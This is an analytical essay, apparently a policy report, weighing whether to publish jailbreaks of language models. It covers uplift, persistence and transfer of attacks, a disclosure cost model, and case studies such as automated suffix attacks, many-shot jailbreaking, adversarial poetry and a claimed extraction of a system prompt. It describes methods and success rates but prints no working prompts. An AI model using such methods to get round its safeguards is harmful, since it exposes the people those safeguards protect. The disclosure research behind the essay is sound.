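An attacker doesn't need a language model to find a fact that is already in a chemistry textbook. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives no points for capability gain when existing tools do the job as well.

How much a jailbreak adds differs a lot between people. A trained chemist loses little when a chatbot refuses to explain a reaction, because he knows which book to open and can tell when it is wrong. A beginner may not know what to search for, so an assistant that answers follow-up questions could add much more for him, but he is also less able to carry out the advice or notice a mistake in it. Without testing, it is unclear whether beginners or experts gain more from the same jailbreak.

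How much a jailbreak adds also depends on the quality of the answers it produces. Older jailbreaks often got a model to comply but made it worse at the task. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes an evaluation of 38 of them in which only two achieved meaningful success while leaving the model reasonably competent, and even those two reduced its competence somewhat. Someone who got a garbled answer might well have done better with a search engine. This was reassuring for a while, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of competence disappears as models become more capable.

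A direct test would give volunteers a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, let half of them use a jailbroken model, and give the other half only a search engine and ordinary software. FAR.AI's leaderboard contains no such comparison, though its researchers plan to add more tests of ability. Until someone runs such a test on current models, estimates of how much more a jailbroken model helps than search will rest mostly on judgement.

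### How long a technique keeps working

As the previous section described, users of criminal forums complained that a working jailbreak lasted a few days or a week. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But blocking one prompt may not block the idea behind it, and several studies suggest that the idea can keep working much longer than the prompt.

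*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 models, ordered by release date. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained what was requested, since a model sometimes agrees and then supplies something useless. The methods generally worked less well on newer models, most clearly within the same family. However, larger models can be more susceptible to elaborate jailbreaks because they are better at following elaborate instructions.

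*aiXamine* reports separate scores for two fixed collections of attacks, "Jailbroken" and "Cipher", and for an adaptive attack, PAIR, which rewrites its request based on the model's earlier replies. A score of 100 means that the model resisted completely.

| Model | Jailbroken (fixed) | Cipher (fixed) | PAIR (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 65 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 97 | 75 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99 | 72 | 41 |
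| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Grok 3 | 68 | 74 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99 | 97 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 95 | 96 | 20 |

The fixed attacks had almost stopped working on every model in the newer generation. The adaptive method still did well against Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 but had lost most of its effectiveness against Claude. A paper that explains how to search for prompts can therefore stay useful for years, long after a published list of prompts has become outdated.

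Because these studies compare models rather than dates, they do not show how long a technique kept working on a particular service after it was published, or whether the paper caused the improvement. A newer model may resist an old attack simply because its developer trained it better. Davies gives one of the few measurements over time. Expert testers broke every system they tried, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

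### Whether it works on other models

A technique adds more if it works on many models, especially ones that were previously hard to break. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 6.7% worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. For the remaining 89% or so, success depended on the model. A prompt that was reliable on one model was least likely to be reliable on another when the two were built from different base models, which are the models produced by the first, long stage of training. Rival companies' models usually have different base models.

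General methods can transfer between models better than individual prompts. *SoK* (2026), a survey, tested attacks by writing prompts for one model and trying them on a second. Some methods transferred well, and several of these had a higher average success rate on the second model than on the first. *SoK* warns that once attackers have access to advanced models, weaker models without comparable safeguards are at greater risk.

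For uplift, however, a jailbreak that carries over from a strong model to a weak one is less worrying, since the attacker could probably have broken the weak one anyway. It would be worse if people could develop an attack on a free model at home and use it against the best-defended systems. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in images, found little sign of this. The researchers built an attack on a small open-weight model and tried it on GPT-5, where the share of harmful answers rose from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it fell from 30% to 20%. They point out that the small model was at least ten times smaller than its targets, and that attacks built on larger models carry over better. The small model's size may therefore explain the weak result, and open models are getting bigger and better.

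### Where a publication adds most

Models still differed widely in their vulnerability to attack in December 2026, when Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 sets of tests. Some of these measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI model reads while working for someone else. iAfrica reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

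Gray Swan works for AI companies, but it says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the 17 test sets with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection. The prompt injection test is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the hidden instructions come from someone other than the model's user. Google's good result does not show that Gemini 4 would pass the test that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July. The tracker's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure is more directly relevant. It suggests that even good defences may fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

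A published technique helps attackers most when the model it breaks is far better than the alternatives and its safeguards otherwise hold. An attacker has no need to break a model that is no better than a free one, or to use a new jailbreak on a model that dozens of old ones still work on. Judging by FAR.AI's results and the browser test, a working universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on one of the best-defended closed models would have met both conditions in July 2026, while the same jailbreak for writing insults would have met neither. Claims that a model is ahead need checking in each case. For example, weaker models later reproduced the results that had caused the alarm over Fable 5.

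A jailbreak for a poorly protected model is fairly safe to publish but teaches people little, since everyone knows the model is easy to break. Finding a way to break a model that had resisted all other attacks is a more important discovery, but publishing it also gives attackers more.

The advantage ends when the developer fixes the weakness or when an equally able open-weight model appears, which at the pace AISI measured would take four to seven months in computer security. It lasts longer if the method also works on the next closed model, because each new release can put the closed models ahead again. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models completed AISI's simulation of the computer network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models could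 do this by about the middle of 2027. Until then, a jailbreak for either OpenAI model could give an attacker a capability that no downloadable model has.

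## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

A description of a jailbreak that gives attackers something new also shows the developer what needs fixing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied when research that people could misuse helps attackers more and when it helps defenders more. They wrote before ChatGPT, and their examples are fake news and cloned voices, but the conditions they listed also apply to jailbreaks.

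### What each side gains

Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use it and would not otherwise have discovered the technique or heard of it from other attackers. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large further investment.

Attackers of middling ability gain the most from a published technique. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A government's hacking team may find the technique without help, and someone who cannot follow the instructions gets nothing from them. The width of the zone depends on what the researchers publish. Ready-made code extends it to beginners, and an idea that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it to expert attackers, who would not have thought of it themselves.

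Defenders, too, benefit only from information that is new to them and that they can use. Warning a company about an obvious danger achieves little, but pointing out one hidden fault among many may be valuable. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone affected to adopt it.

Knowledge meant for defenders can also help attackers. Grover, a model built at the University of Washington to write fake news for research, came with a detector for its articles. When the team discarded the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the team first trained the detector on many such articles. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to give detectors away freely.

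Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense. If ten groups reason this way, all ten publish, so each should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. The combined effect of old techniques in FAR.AI's tests suggests that Shevlane and Dafoe were right to worry.

The framework covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and letting outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on. A publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could therefore still be worthwhile.

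### Is a jailbreak like a software bug?

People arguing about AI disclosure have borrowed heavily from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. The company called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two critics, both students at Brown University, rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that disclosure of software flaws was often delayed by only about a month.

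Shevlane and Dafoe think software is unusually well suited to openness because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same building. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

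Shevlane and Dafoe's example from AI is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. The two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

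A jailbreak is more like a software flaw than the cloned voice is, because it exploits a product that its maker can change. Their conclusion therefore doesn't settle whether publishing jailbreaks helps defenders more than attackers. Jailbreaks and software flaws can be compared by what counts as a fix, how complete it is, who must apply it, and how anyone can tell that it worked.

A programmer fixes a software bug by changing the code that causes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a box on a website and the database behind the site obeys it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A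 language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by training the model, or a safety classifier in front of it, to recognise that kind of attack.

Defenders can learn to block a kind of jailbreak from a single example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with one successful example of each of six kinds. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example and trained a classifier on them. On average across three models, attacks of the same form then succeeded 99.6% less often.

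The fix was less effective against modified attacks. When the researchers changed the jailbreaks in ways that were new to the classifier, the success rate fell by 93.6%, so about one in sixteen of the previously successful attacks still worked. That is a good result for a defence based on one example, but a patient attacker can make many attempts. The researchers had also prepared these modifications in advance, whereas a real attacker could adjust to the new classifier.

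David C doubts that developers will ever completely prevent prompt injection, because a language model predicts what text comes next and does not separate instructions from data internally. He also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attacks can be reworded in endless ways. He is writing about instructions hidden in documents, but his point about rewording applies equally to jailbreaks. Davies reported that expert testers have so far broken every system they tried, which fits David C's view.

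The developer of a closed model can deploy a fix more easily than most software makers because it changes the model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. By contrast, SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than ten years after its discovery, because few website owners had protected themselves. The developer's advantage shrinks when the same weakness affects several companies, since each must fix its own model. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore describes universal jailbreaks of leading models as a coordination problem rather than one company's bug. The advantage disappears with open-weight models because the people most likely to misuse a copy have no reason to replace it.

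A jailbreak fix is also harder to verify than a software fix. *Security bugs*, the rules for reporting security flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), requires a "reproducer", which is a way to trigger the bug. Developers run it again after writing a patch. An AI developer can likewise resend the jailbreak, but if the model refuses, that reveals little about whether it would refuse the thousands of possible variations. The developer must also check that the model still answers innocent questions. Peng and colleagues tested this with ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that their best defence made the model refuse only slightly more of them. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that research on such attacks is making no progress, gives a more basic reason for the difficulty: a general-purpose model has no single, well-defined task to secure, so researchers struggle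 to agree on what a successful defence would be.

British officials have welcomed the idea of treating AI safeguards somewhat like software. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a joint article in which the NCSC and the AI Security Institute favoured programmes that invite outsiders to report ways round safeguards. Despite the headline, they did not endorse publishing jailbreaks immediately. The two bodies called for more research on how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses, how companies could handle attacks that work on several models, and how public such programmes should be.

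### The case for publishing

The most common argument for publishing is that attackers may already know the technique. If criminals are using it, secrecy keeps it only from the people who could defend against it. This argument is convincing for simple tricks, such as claiming to work on a legitimate project, which the former members of Boko Haram described. It is much less convincing for a technique that took experts weeks to develop. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. A foreign intelligence agency may know a technique that thousands of fraudsters do not. The Brown students showed that capable outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 from published research, but very few people could have come up with the original ideas in that research.

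Supporters of publishing also say that a company that can keep a weakness secret has less reason to spend money on fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the secrecy agreements AI companies ask researchers to sign protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They add that companies may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence. Some companies also have no way to receive private reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies offered no channel for reporting weaknesses.

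Researchers can put pressure on a company without publishing immediately. A company that expects a researcher to publish in three months has a reason to act now, and criminals learn nothing in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize secrecy but still want an embargo of limited length. This seems sufficient when a company reads the reports it receives. If the company ignores them, the researcher will eventually have to publish something, or the threat of publication will stop working.

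Publishing also lets outsiders check safety claims. A company that says its model resists jailbreaks has an interest in being believed, and anyone who knows the attack method can repeat the test. But experts can check in private, often with better access than the public would get. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes such work with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI used the findings to improve them. For these companies, private testing probably finds more than a published paper would. However, the testing is voluntary, so a company with bad safeguards can avoid it, and the public must trust the testers' account.

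Publication can also inform other developers, including small ones that nobody would have thought to notify. Large companies need it less because they can share information privately, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an agreement to do so among members of the Frontier Model Forum. Shevlane and Dafoe add that when the defenders are large technology companies, they are often the most likely to have found the weakness anyway. A small firm that has built its product on an open-weight model is outside the private agreements and may employ no one to look for jailbreaks, so it could benefit a great deal from a paper that explains the problem and a defence.

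Finally, developers need attacks to test their defences against. Peng and colleagues built their test from six jailbreaks that other people had published, and released it so that others could improve on their results. They also mention that leading defences have failed publicly within hours of release. Without those public failures, developers might have relied on defences that did not work.

This argument supports publishing some attacks, but not all. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, observes that researchers still test defences with one of the original automated attacks and seldom use its slightly improved successors. A small, well-chosen collection of attacks may therefore be enough for most testing. Researchers could also share a dangerous new attack only with people building defences, although they would then have to decide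 whom to trust.

### The case against publishing

The most direct objection to publishing is that it gives a technique to people who could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe use the hackers' term "script kiddie" for someone who runs attack programs written by others. Such a person can use a program without knowing why it works. A jailbreak that only has to be copied as text takes even less skill. Supporters of publishing can answer that beginners on criminal forums have had little success with AI so far. That is reassuring about the average beginner, but a prompt that works without skill removes one of the reasons beginners fail.

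Some weaknesses also have no quick fix, so publishing them gives attackers something to use while defenders can do little in response. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with research on how to make a virus that is very hard to vaccinate against. Google similarly does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks because, in its view, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

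Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports their claim that a particular attack can be blocked quickly. It doesn't show that anyone can quickly remove the underlying weakness, and Google's position seems stronger on that point. But slow repairs are a poor reason for having no way to report a weakness. If a full repair takes years, the developer should want to hear about the weakness early and have it stay secret for longer than a few months.

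Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, a paper showing how to strip away its safeguards stays useful to attackers for as long as people keep copies of the model. The paper may still persuade developers to remove dangerous material before training the next model, or not to release that model's files at all. Those are large benefits, but a convincing demonstration could achieve them without making the instructions public.

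The essay on ICLR Blogposts also objects to the quality of the research. It compares work on jailbreaks to ImageNet, a long-running contest to improve a score for recognising images. It argues that many papers take a known way of breaking a model, change it slightly and report that it succeeds 5% more often. In its view, researchers learn nothing from another fictional scenario if everyone knows that role-play can break a model. They also learn nothing from a small change that gets an old attack past a new patch, because they already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. The essay still supports two kinds of attack paper, those that break a defence people believed to be robust and those that examine new kinds of system, such as models that also process images.

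The essay also answers some objections. It accepts that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, but argues that they should still try. It largely agrees that minor papers bring people into the field, some of whom may later do better work, but says it would be better if they started on more promising problems. In response to the view that models are becoming more robust in practice, it argues that much of the improvement comes from surrounding a model with other, secret components, which makes it harder for scientists to find out what has improved.

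A paper that teaches defenders almost nothing has too little benefit to justify even a small risk. But if it adds almost nothing to what everyone knows, it will usually teach attackers little too. The essay therefore gives a better reason not to write such papers than to fear them. The papers it calls for are much more dangerous to publish carelessly, because an attack on a defence that everyone believed to be robust gives attackers something they didn't have.

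### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when publication reduces harm. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from measurements.

Suppose that once a technique is widely known, it leads to *a* harmful uses a month until the developer fixes it. If the person who found it reports it privately instead, a share *r* of those uses will happen anyway, because some attackers discover the technique themselves or learn it from each other. The fix takes *Tp* months if the finder publishes and *Ts* months if the finder reports privately. Publication then leads to *a* × *Tp* harmful uses, and private reporting leads to *r* × *a* × *Ts*. Publication does less harm only if

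*Tp* < *r* × *Ts*

The number *a* has dropped out. It determines how much is at stake, but not which choice is better.

If few attackers would find the technique on their own, publication has to make the fix much faster. With *r* = 0.2 and *Ts* = 3, publication does less harm only if the developer fixes the published technique within 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If most of the harm would happen anyway, a small speedup is enough. With *r* = 0.9 and *Ts* = 6, publication does less harm as long as the fix takes less than 5.4 months.

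Private reports sometimes produce fast fixes. Burges Salmon says the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take remote control of a user's session under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Publishing the flaws could hardly have protected users better, even if attackers had been about to find them. But the flaws were partly conventional software bugs, so OpenAI's speed is weak evidence of how fast a company can deal with a jailbreak.

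When no fix is possible, publication adds (1 − *r*) × *a* harmful uses every month for as long as people use the model. With *a* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, that is eight more a month. Publication would be harmless only if every attacker who would use the technique already had it (*r* = 1).

The result is very different if the developer could fix the weakness but ignores private reports. Suppose publicity would force a fix within a month. Publishing would then lead to ten harmful uses before the fix, while staying silent would lead to two a month indefinitely, which adds up to more harm after the fifth month.

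Coordinated disclosure is meant to combine the secrecy of a private report with the pressure of publication. In this example, *a* is still 10 and *r* is still 0.2, and the developer would take three months to deal with a private report if nobody hurried it. The finder sets a deadline of two months.

| What the finder does | What the developer does | Harmful uses before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Fixes it in 1 month | 10 |
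| Reports privately with no deadline | Fixes it in 3 months | 6 |
| Reports privately with a 2-month deadline | Meets the deadline | 4 |
| Reports privately with a 2-month deadline, then publishes | Fixes it 1 month after the deadline | 14 |

The deadline gives the best result if the developer meets it and the worst if it does not. If the developer misses the deadline, attackers have two months of limited use followed by a month in which everyone knows the technique. A finder who can see that the fix is nearly ready therefore has good reason to wait a little longer. But if developers know that a finder always waits, the deadline puts no more pressure on them than having no deadline would.

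The model counts all harmful uses equally, although one attack with a biological weapon would matter more than thousands of fraudulent emails. It assumes that *a* and *r* stay constant, but *r* would probably rise during a long embargo as more people found the technique. It also assumes that a fix is complete, but the harm from publication continues after *Tp* if attackers can adapt the published idea to get past the fix or use it on another company's AI model.

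The model also leaves out some benefits of publishing. Other developers can learn from a published technique, and governments and customers can learn which products to trust. It further assumes that somebody has looked for the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some skilled researchers already avoid official programmes because of the secrecy rules. If researchers can never publish, fewer may search, leaving more weaknesses for attackers to find first.

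Estimating *r* also requires deciding, as a matter of principle, whether to count harm that other researchers might cause anyway by publishing the same technique. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this harm out, which lowers *r* and makes publication harder to justify.

### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

For ordinary software bugs, some programmers now think *r* is close to 1. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a message sent to the public mailing list oss-security on 28 April, describes a flood of reports from people using language models to search for security flaws. Stanley, who coordinates such reports for several large free-software projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a bug that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such bugs secret while his colleagues worked on them.

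Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in a reply to the same thread that a model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal. Others had seen signs of this in duplicate reports. Lang (2026), who works at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups were reporting the same bugs while those bugs were still under embargo. Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, was getting duplicate reports within the few days it took to complete a fix. At Samba, a project for sharing files between computers, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people had reported perhaps a third of the valid security bugs more than once.

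These are impressions from busy maintainers, but they come from several unrelated projects. They may understate how often people find the same bug, since criminals do not send in reports. They are not estimates of *r*, which depends on how many criminals found a bug and what they used it for. Two researchers finding a bug in the same week shows only that a criminal could have found it.

Keeping reports secret also takes work. Stanley explained in a follow-up the next day that his projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidental leaks. If the reports were public, the wider community could help with the repairs. Bachmeyer later added that the extra work of keeping reports private can itself delay a patch. In the worked example, AI would then be raising both *r* and *Ts*, and each increase favours publication.

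One participant, writing under the name ROI AI, objected that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers. Stanley passed on a better objection from colleagues. They argued that language models are slow and expensive to use, so saying that anyone could find a bug this way amounts to saying that anyone could find any bug with enough time and money. The same day, Tarreau (2026), another Linux developer, wrote that a determined person can run a small model several times and that larger models only find the same things faster, which weakens this objection.

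Bagnall pointed out that AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement. This makes it more important for everyone to install the patch at the same time, which requires some coordination beforehand. That is a good reason to prepare the release of a fix privately, even when the bug is unlikely to stay secret for long.

Stanley eventually decided to keep embargoes but to continue reminding his colleagues to avoid them unless necessary. Tarreau had gone further and was releasing fixes immediately, leaving unnecessary details out of the public notes, because "embargoes now play against security". Coopersmith (2026) noted in May that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that direct internet traffic seemed to agree with Stanley's original suggestion. According to Tom's Hardware, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found by AI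 were "pretty much by definition not secret".

Under the Linux kernel's current rules, people should treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often report the same one on the same day. But they should not publish the reproducer, which shows how to trigger the bug, and should instead offer it to the maintainers privately. Everyone can then know about the bug and help fix it, while an attacker still has to work out how to trigger it.

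The programmers were discussing bugs in ordinary software, and their reasoning applies only partly to jailbreaks. Programs can search for jailbreaks too, so keeping one secret achieves little on a model as poorly defended as Grok 4.5 was in July 2026. But FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a skilled researcher does break one of those models, criminals will not necessarily do the same soon after.

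Publishing a flaw also helps defenders more when many people can fix it. Programmers anywhere can write and test a patch for a public Linux bug, but only Anthropic can change Claude, and only OpenAI can change GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing a jailbreak for either model may make the company hurry, but volunteers can't repair the model. The finder of such a jailbreak therefore has less reason to publish it than the finder of a Linux bug, even if attackers are equally likely to discover both.

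## How much of a technique have its finders chosen to publish?

Real finders can choose how much detail to publish about a weakness, and they can tell the developer more than they tell the public. In the worked example, the finder had only two options, which were to publish the technique or keep it from the public.

| What the finder releases | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
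| Working prompts or code | A test that anyone can repeat before and after a fix | Something to copy until the developer blocks it |
| The method, without working prompts | An explanation of the weakness, from which they can build their own tests | A starting point, if they have the skill to do the rest |
| Only the fact that a weakness exists | A warning, but nothing to repair | Encouragement to keep looking |
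| A private report | The details, but only for the developers who receive the report | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing from this finder, but the weakness stays open for them to discover |

Withholding the prompts protects people only if the prompts are hard to write. Someone who has read only a description of a method that takes months of engineering still has most of the work to do, but if the whole idea fits in a sentence, a reader may be able to write them in an afternoon.

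Announcing that a technique exists, without describing it, can also help attackers. FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and found none. A criminal with the same result might give up, but if he then heard that somebody had found one, he would know that it was worth continuing.

### An attack published in full

One of the best-known attack papers is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, but this team used a program to search for them. They released the attack, printed complete examples in the paper and put their collection of harmful test requests online.

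"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" called it important "to disclose this research in full" because the attack was easy to build, similar methods had appeared in earlier papers, and any dedicated team could have discovered it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the paper predicted little added harm "for the time being". It predicted that the risk would grow as people began to use language models in systems that act on their own.

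The team told the companies behind the closed models before publishing, so this was not full disclosure in the computer security sense. The researchers expected the printed examples to stop working as a result, but wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could adequately address the underlying weakness.

Other researchers took up the attack quickly. Zou, Wang and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the paper was cited more than 400 times in less than a year, that many teams improved on the method, and that the paper started a rush of research into both jailbreaks and defences. This account comes from the website of Gray Swan, an AI security company headed by one of the researchers, so it is not neutral. But DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) likewise reports that major developers regularly use such attacks to test and train their models.

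The benefit to defenders is therefore fairly well documented. There is little sign that criminals use the attack, and Hughes and colleagues hardly saw complex attacks of this kind on underground forums. But anyone can get the improved versions, and the original researchers still considered them among the best fully automated ways to break a model's safeguards in their later account.

Carlini, a member of the team, has published much less about other weaknesses he found. He recalls in *Why I attack* that he used to look for security holes in websites, report them to the developers and move on. He did not usually publish them, even after a fix, because there was nothing to learn from one particular hole. The exceptions were open-source programs whose developers wanted an official record of the flaw. By that standard, a general attack that works on many models is worth a paper, unlike one more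 prompt that works on a single chatbot.

### Telling competitors first

In 2024, Anthropic found a jailbreak that uses the very long inputs newer models accept. It worked on Anthropic's own models and on those of other companies. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), before publishing, the company briefed other developers, shared the details confidentially with many academics and competitors, and put some protections on its own systems. On 2 April, it published a paper and a blog post that explained the method in plain language. The post contains shortened illustrations but no complete working prompt.

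Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It had found the problem difficult and wanted more researchers to work on a fix. It also wanted AI companies and researchers to get used to sharing such discoveries openly with each other. Anthropic thought others would soon find the technique, if they hadn't already, because it was so simple and so close to earlier work. Finally, the company did not think the models of the time posed catastrophic risks, and it wanted to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

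Two of these reasons match quantities in the worked example. If others are about to discover a technique anyway, *r* is high, and if publicity brings in more people to work on the problem, *Tp* is shorter than *Ts*. Anthropic did not estimate either quantity. Its wish for companies to share discoveries is a weaker argument for telling the public, because it had already briefed many of them confidentially. Publication mainly informed researchers and small developers who had not been briefed, along with any attackers who had not thought of the technique themselves.

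The fixes were incomplete. Accepting only shorter inputs would have ended the problem, but customers would have lost a useful feature. After extra refusal training, the attack still worked but needed a longer input. Anthropic had more success with checking and altering requests before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* quotes the researchers' warning that a full fix might not be possible. It is unclear how far the other companies had got with their fixes by the day of publication.

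Unusually, Anthropic was both the finder and one of the affected developers, so it could protect its own product first and choose when to publish. An outside researcher has to rely on a company's word that a fix is coming. Nobody has traced any of the crimes described earlier to this technique, although its public description would have saved a criminal from having to reinvent it.

Some of the reasons given for publishing in 2023 and 2024 are weaker now. Zou and colleagues thought publication would add little harm at the time, and Anthropic relied on the limited abilities of the models it had then. By June 2026, a single reported weakness was enough to take Fable 5 out of public use. A researcher who finds an equally general attack on today's best models can still argue that others would discover it, but can no longer assume that the models are too weak to do much harm.

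### The poems nobody printed

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answered harmful requests written as verse. They wrote 20 poems by hand and tried each one once on each of 25 models from nine companies. The poems got an unsafe answer 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on the smallest GPT-5 model to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

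The researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the original requests to 43% for the rewritten ones. Success rates for the rewritten requests again varied widely between companies: 72% on DeepSeek's models, 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the verse than to the originals.

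The paper describes the method but includes none of the harmful poems. It shows their general form with a harmless poem about baking a cake. The researchers told WIRED that the real verses were too dangerous to share, and that they were being cautious because the technique is "probably easier than one might think" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025).

If the technique is that easy, holding back the poems doesn't protect much, because the paper's title contains the main idea. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told DW that no specialist writer had worked on the prompts and that he and his colleagues might have been "terrible poets", so a hostile reader could presumably do about as well. Holding back the poems did keep ready-made prompts, including some about biological and chemical weapons, from the public.

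Outsiders who want to check the results lose more. The main text gives success rates of 45% to 55% for Anthropic's models on the handwritten poems, but the results table has 45%, 35% and 10%. The introduction mentions human checks on 5% of the answers, while the methods section describes checks on 600 of roughly 60,000, which is 1%. These may be editing mistakes, but they are harder to dismiss when nobody outside the team can repeat the experiment. The automatic judges could also count an answer as unsafe merely because the model went along with a request. An independent laboratory with confidential access to the poems and answers could have checked how useful the answers were.

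Euronews (2025) reported on 1 December that the researchers had warned all the affected companies before publishing and given them the full dataset, but that only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* adds that Meta declined to comment. The other companies may have fixed the problem without replying, but their silence meant the researchers could not know whether the warning had reached anyone able to act on it.

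By May 2026 the researchers had tricked 31 systems with verse, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a republished New York Times article. The article also prints a line of verse as an example, which is more than the paper did. It mentions neither a fix for the technique nor a crime that involved it. Bisconti told the newspaper that poetry was just one of many styles that could get a request past the safeguards, a comment that The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) also carried. If he is right, a developer that trained its models only to recognise dangerous poems would leave most of the weakness in place. Publishing the general finding was therefore useful, and it could be done without publishing the poems.

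### Announcing a jailbreak without showing it

In June 2026, soon after the release of Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who specialises in jailbreaks, publicly claimed to have got past the model's safeguards. He later posted what he described as its system prompt. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic did not confirm that the prompt was real and said that his examples did not prove a true jailbreak of its main protections.

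On 24 July, Pliny said he was withholding a universal jailbreak he claimed to have found. No independent confirmation has come to light, nor has any related fix or misuse. In June, Anthropic and outside experts at least had examples to argue about. Without examples, readers have only the finder's reputation to help them judge whether a claim is true, exaggerated or simply good publicity. Withholding a technique protects users if the finder also gives the developer the details, but otherwise the developer can do little about the warning.

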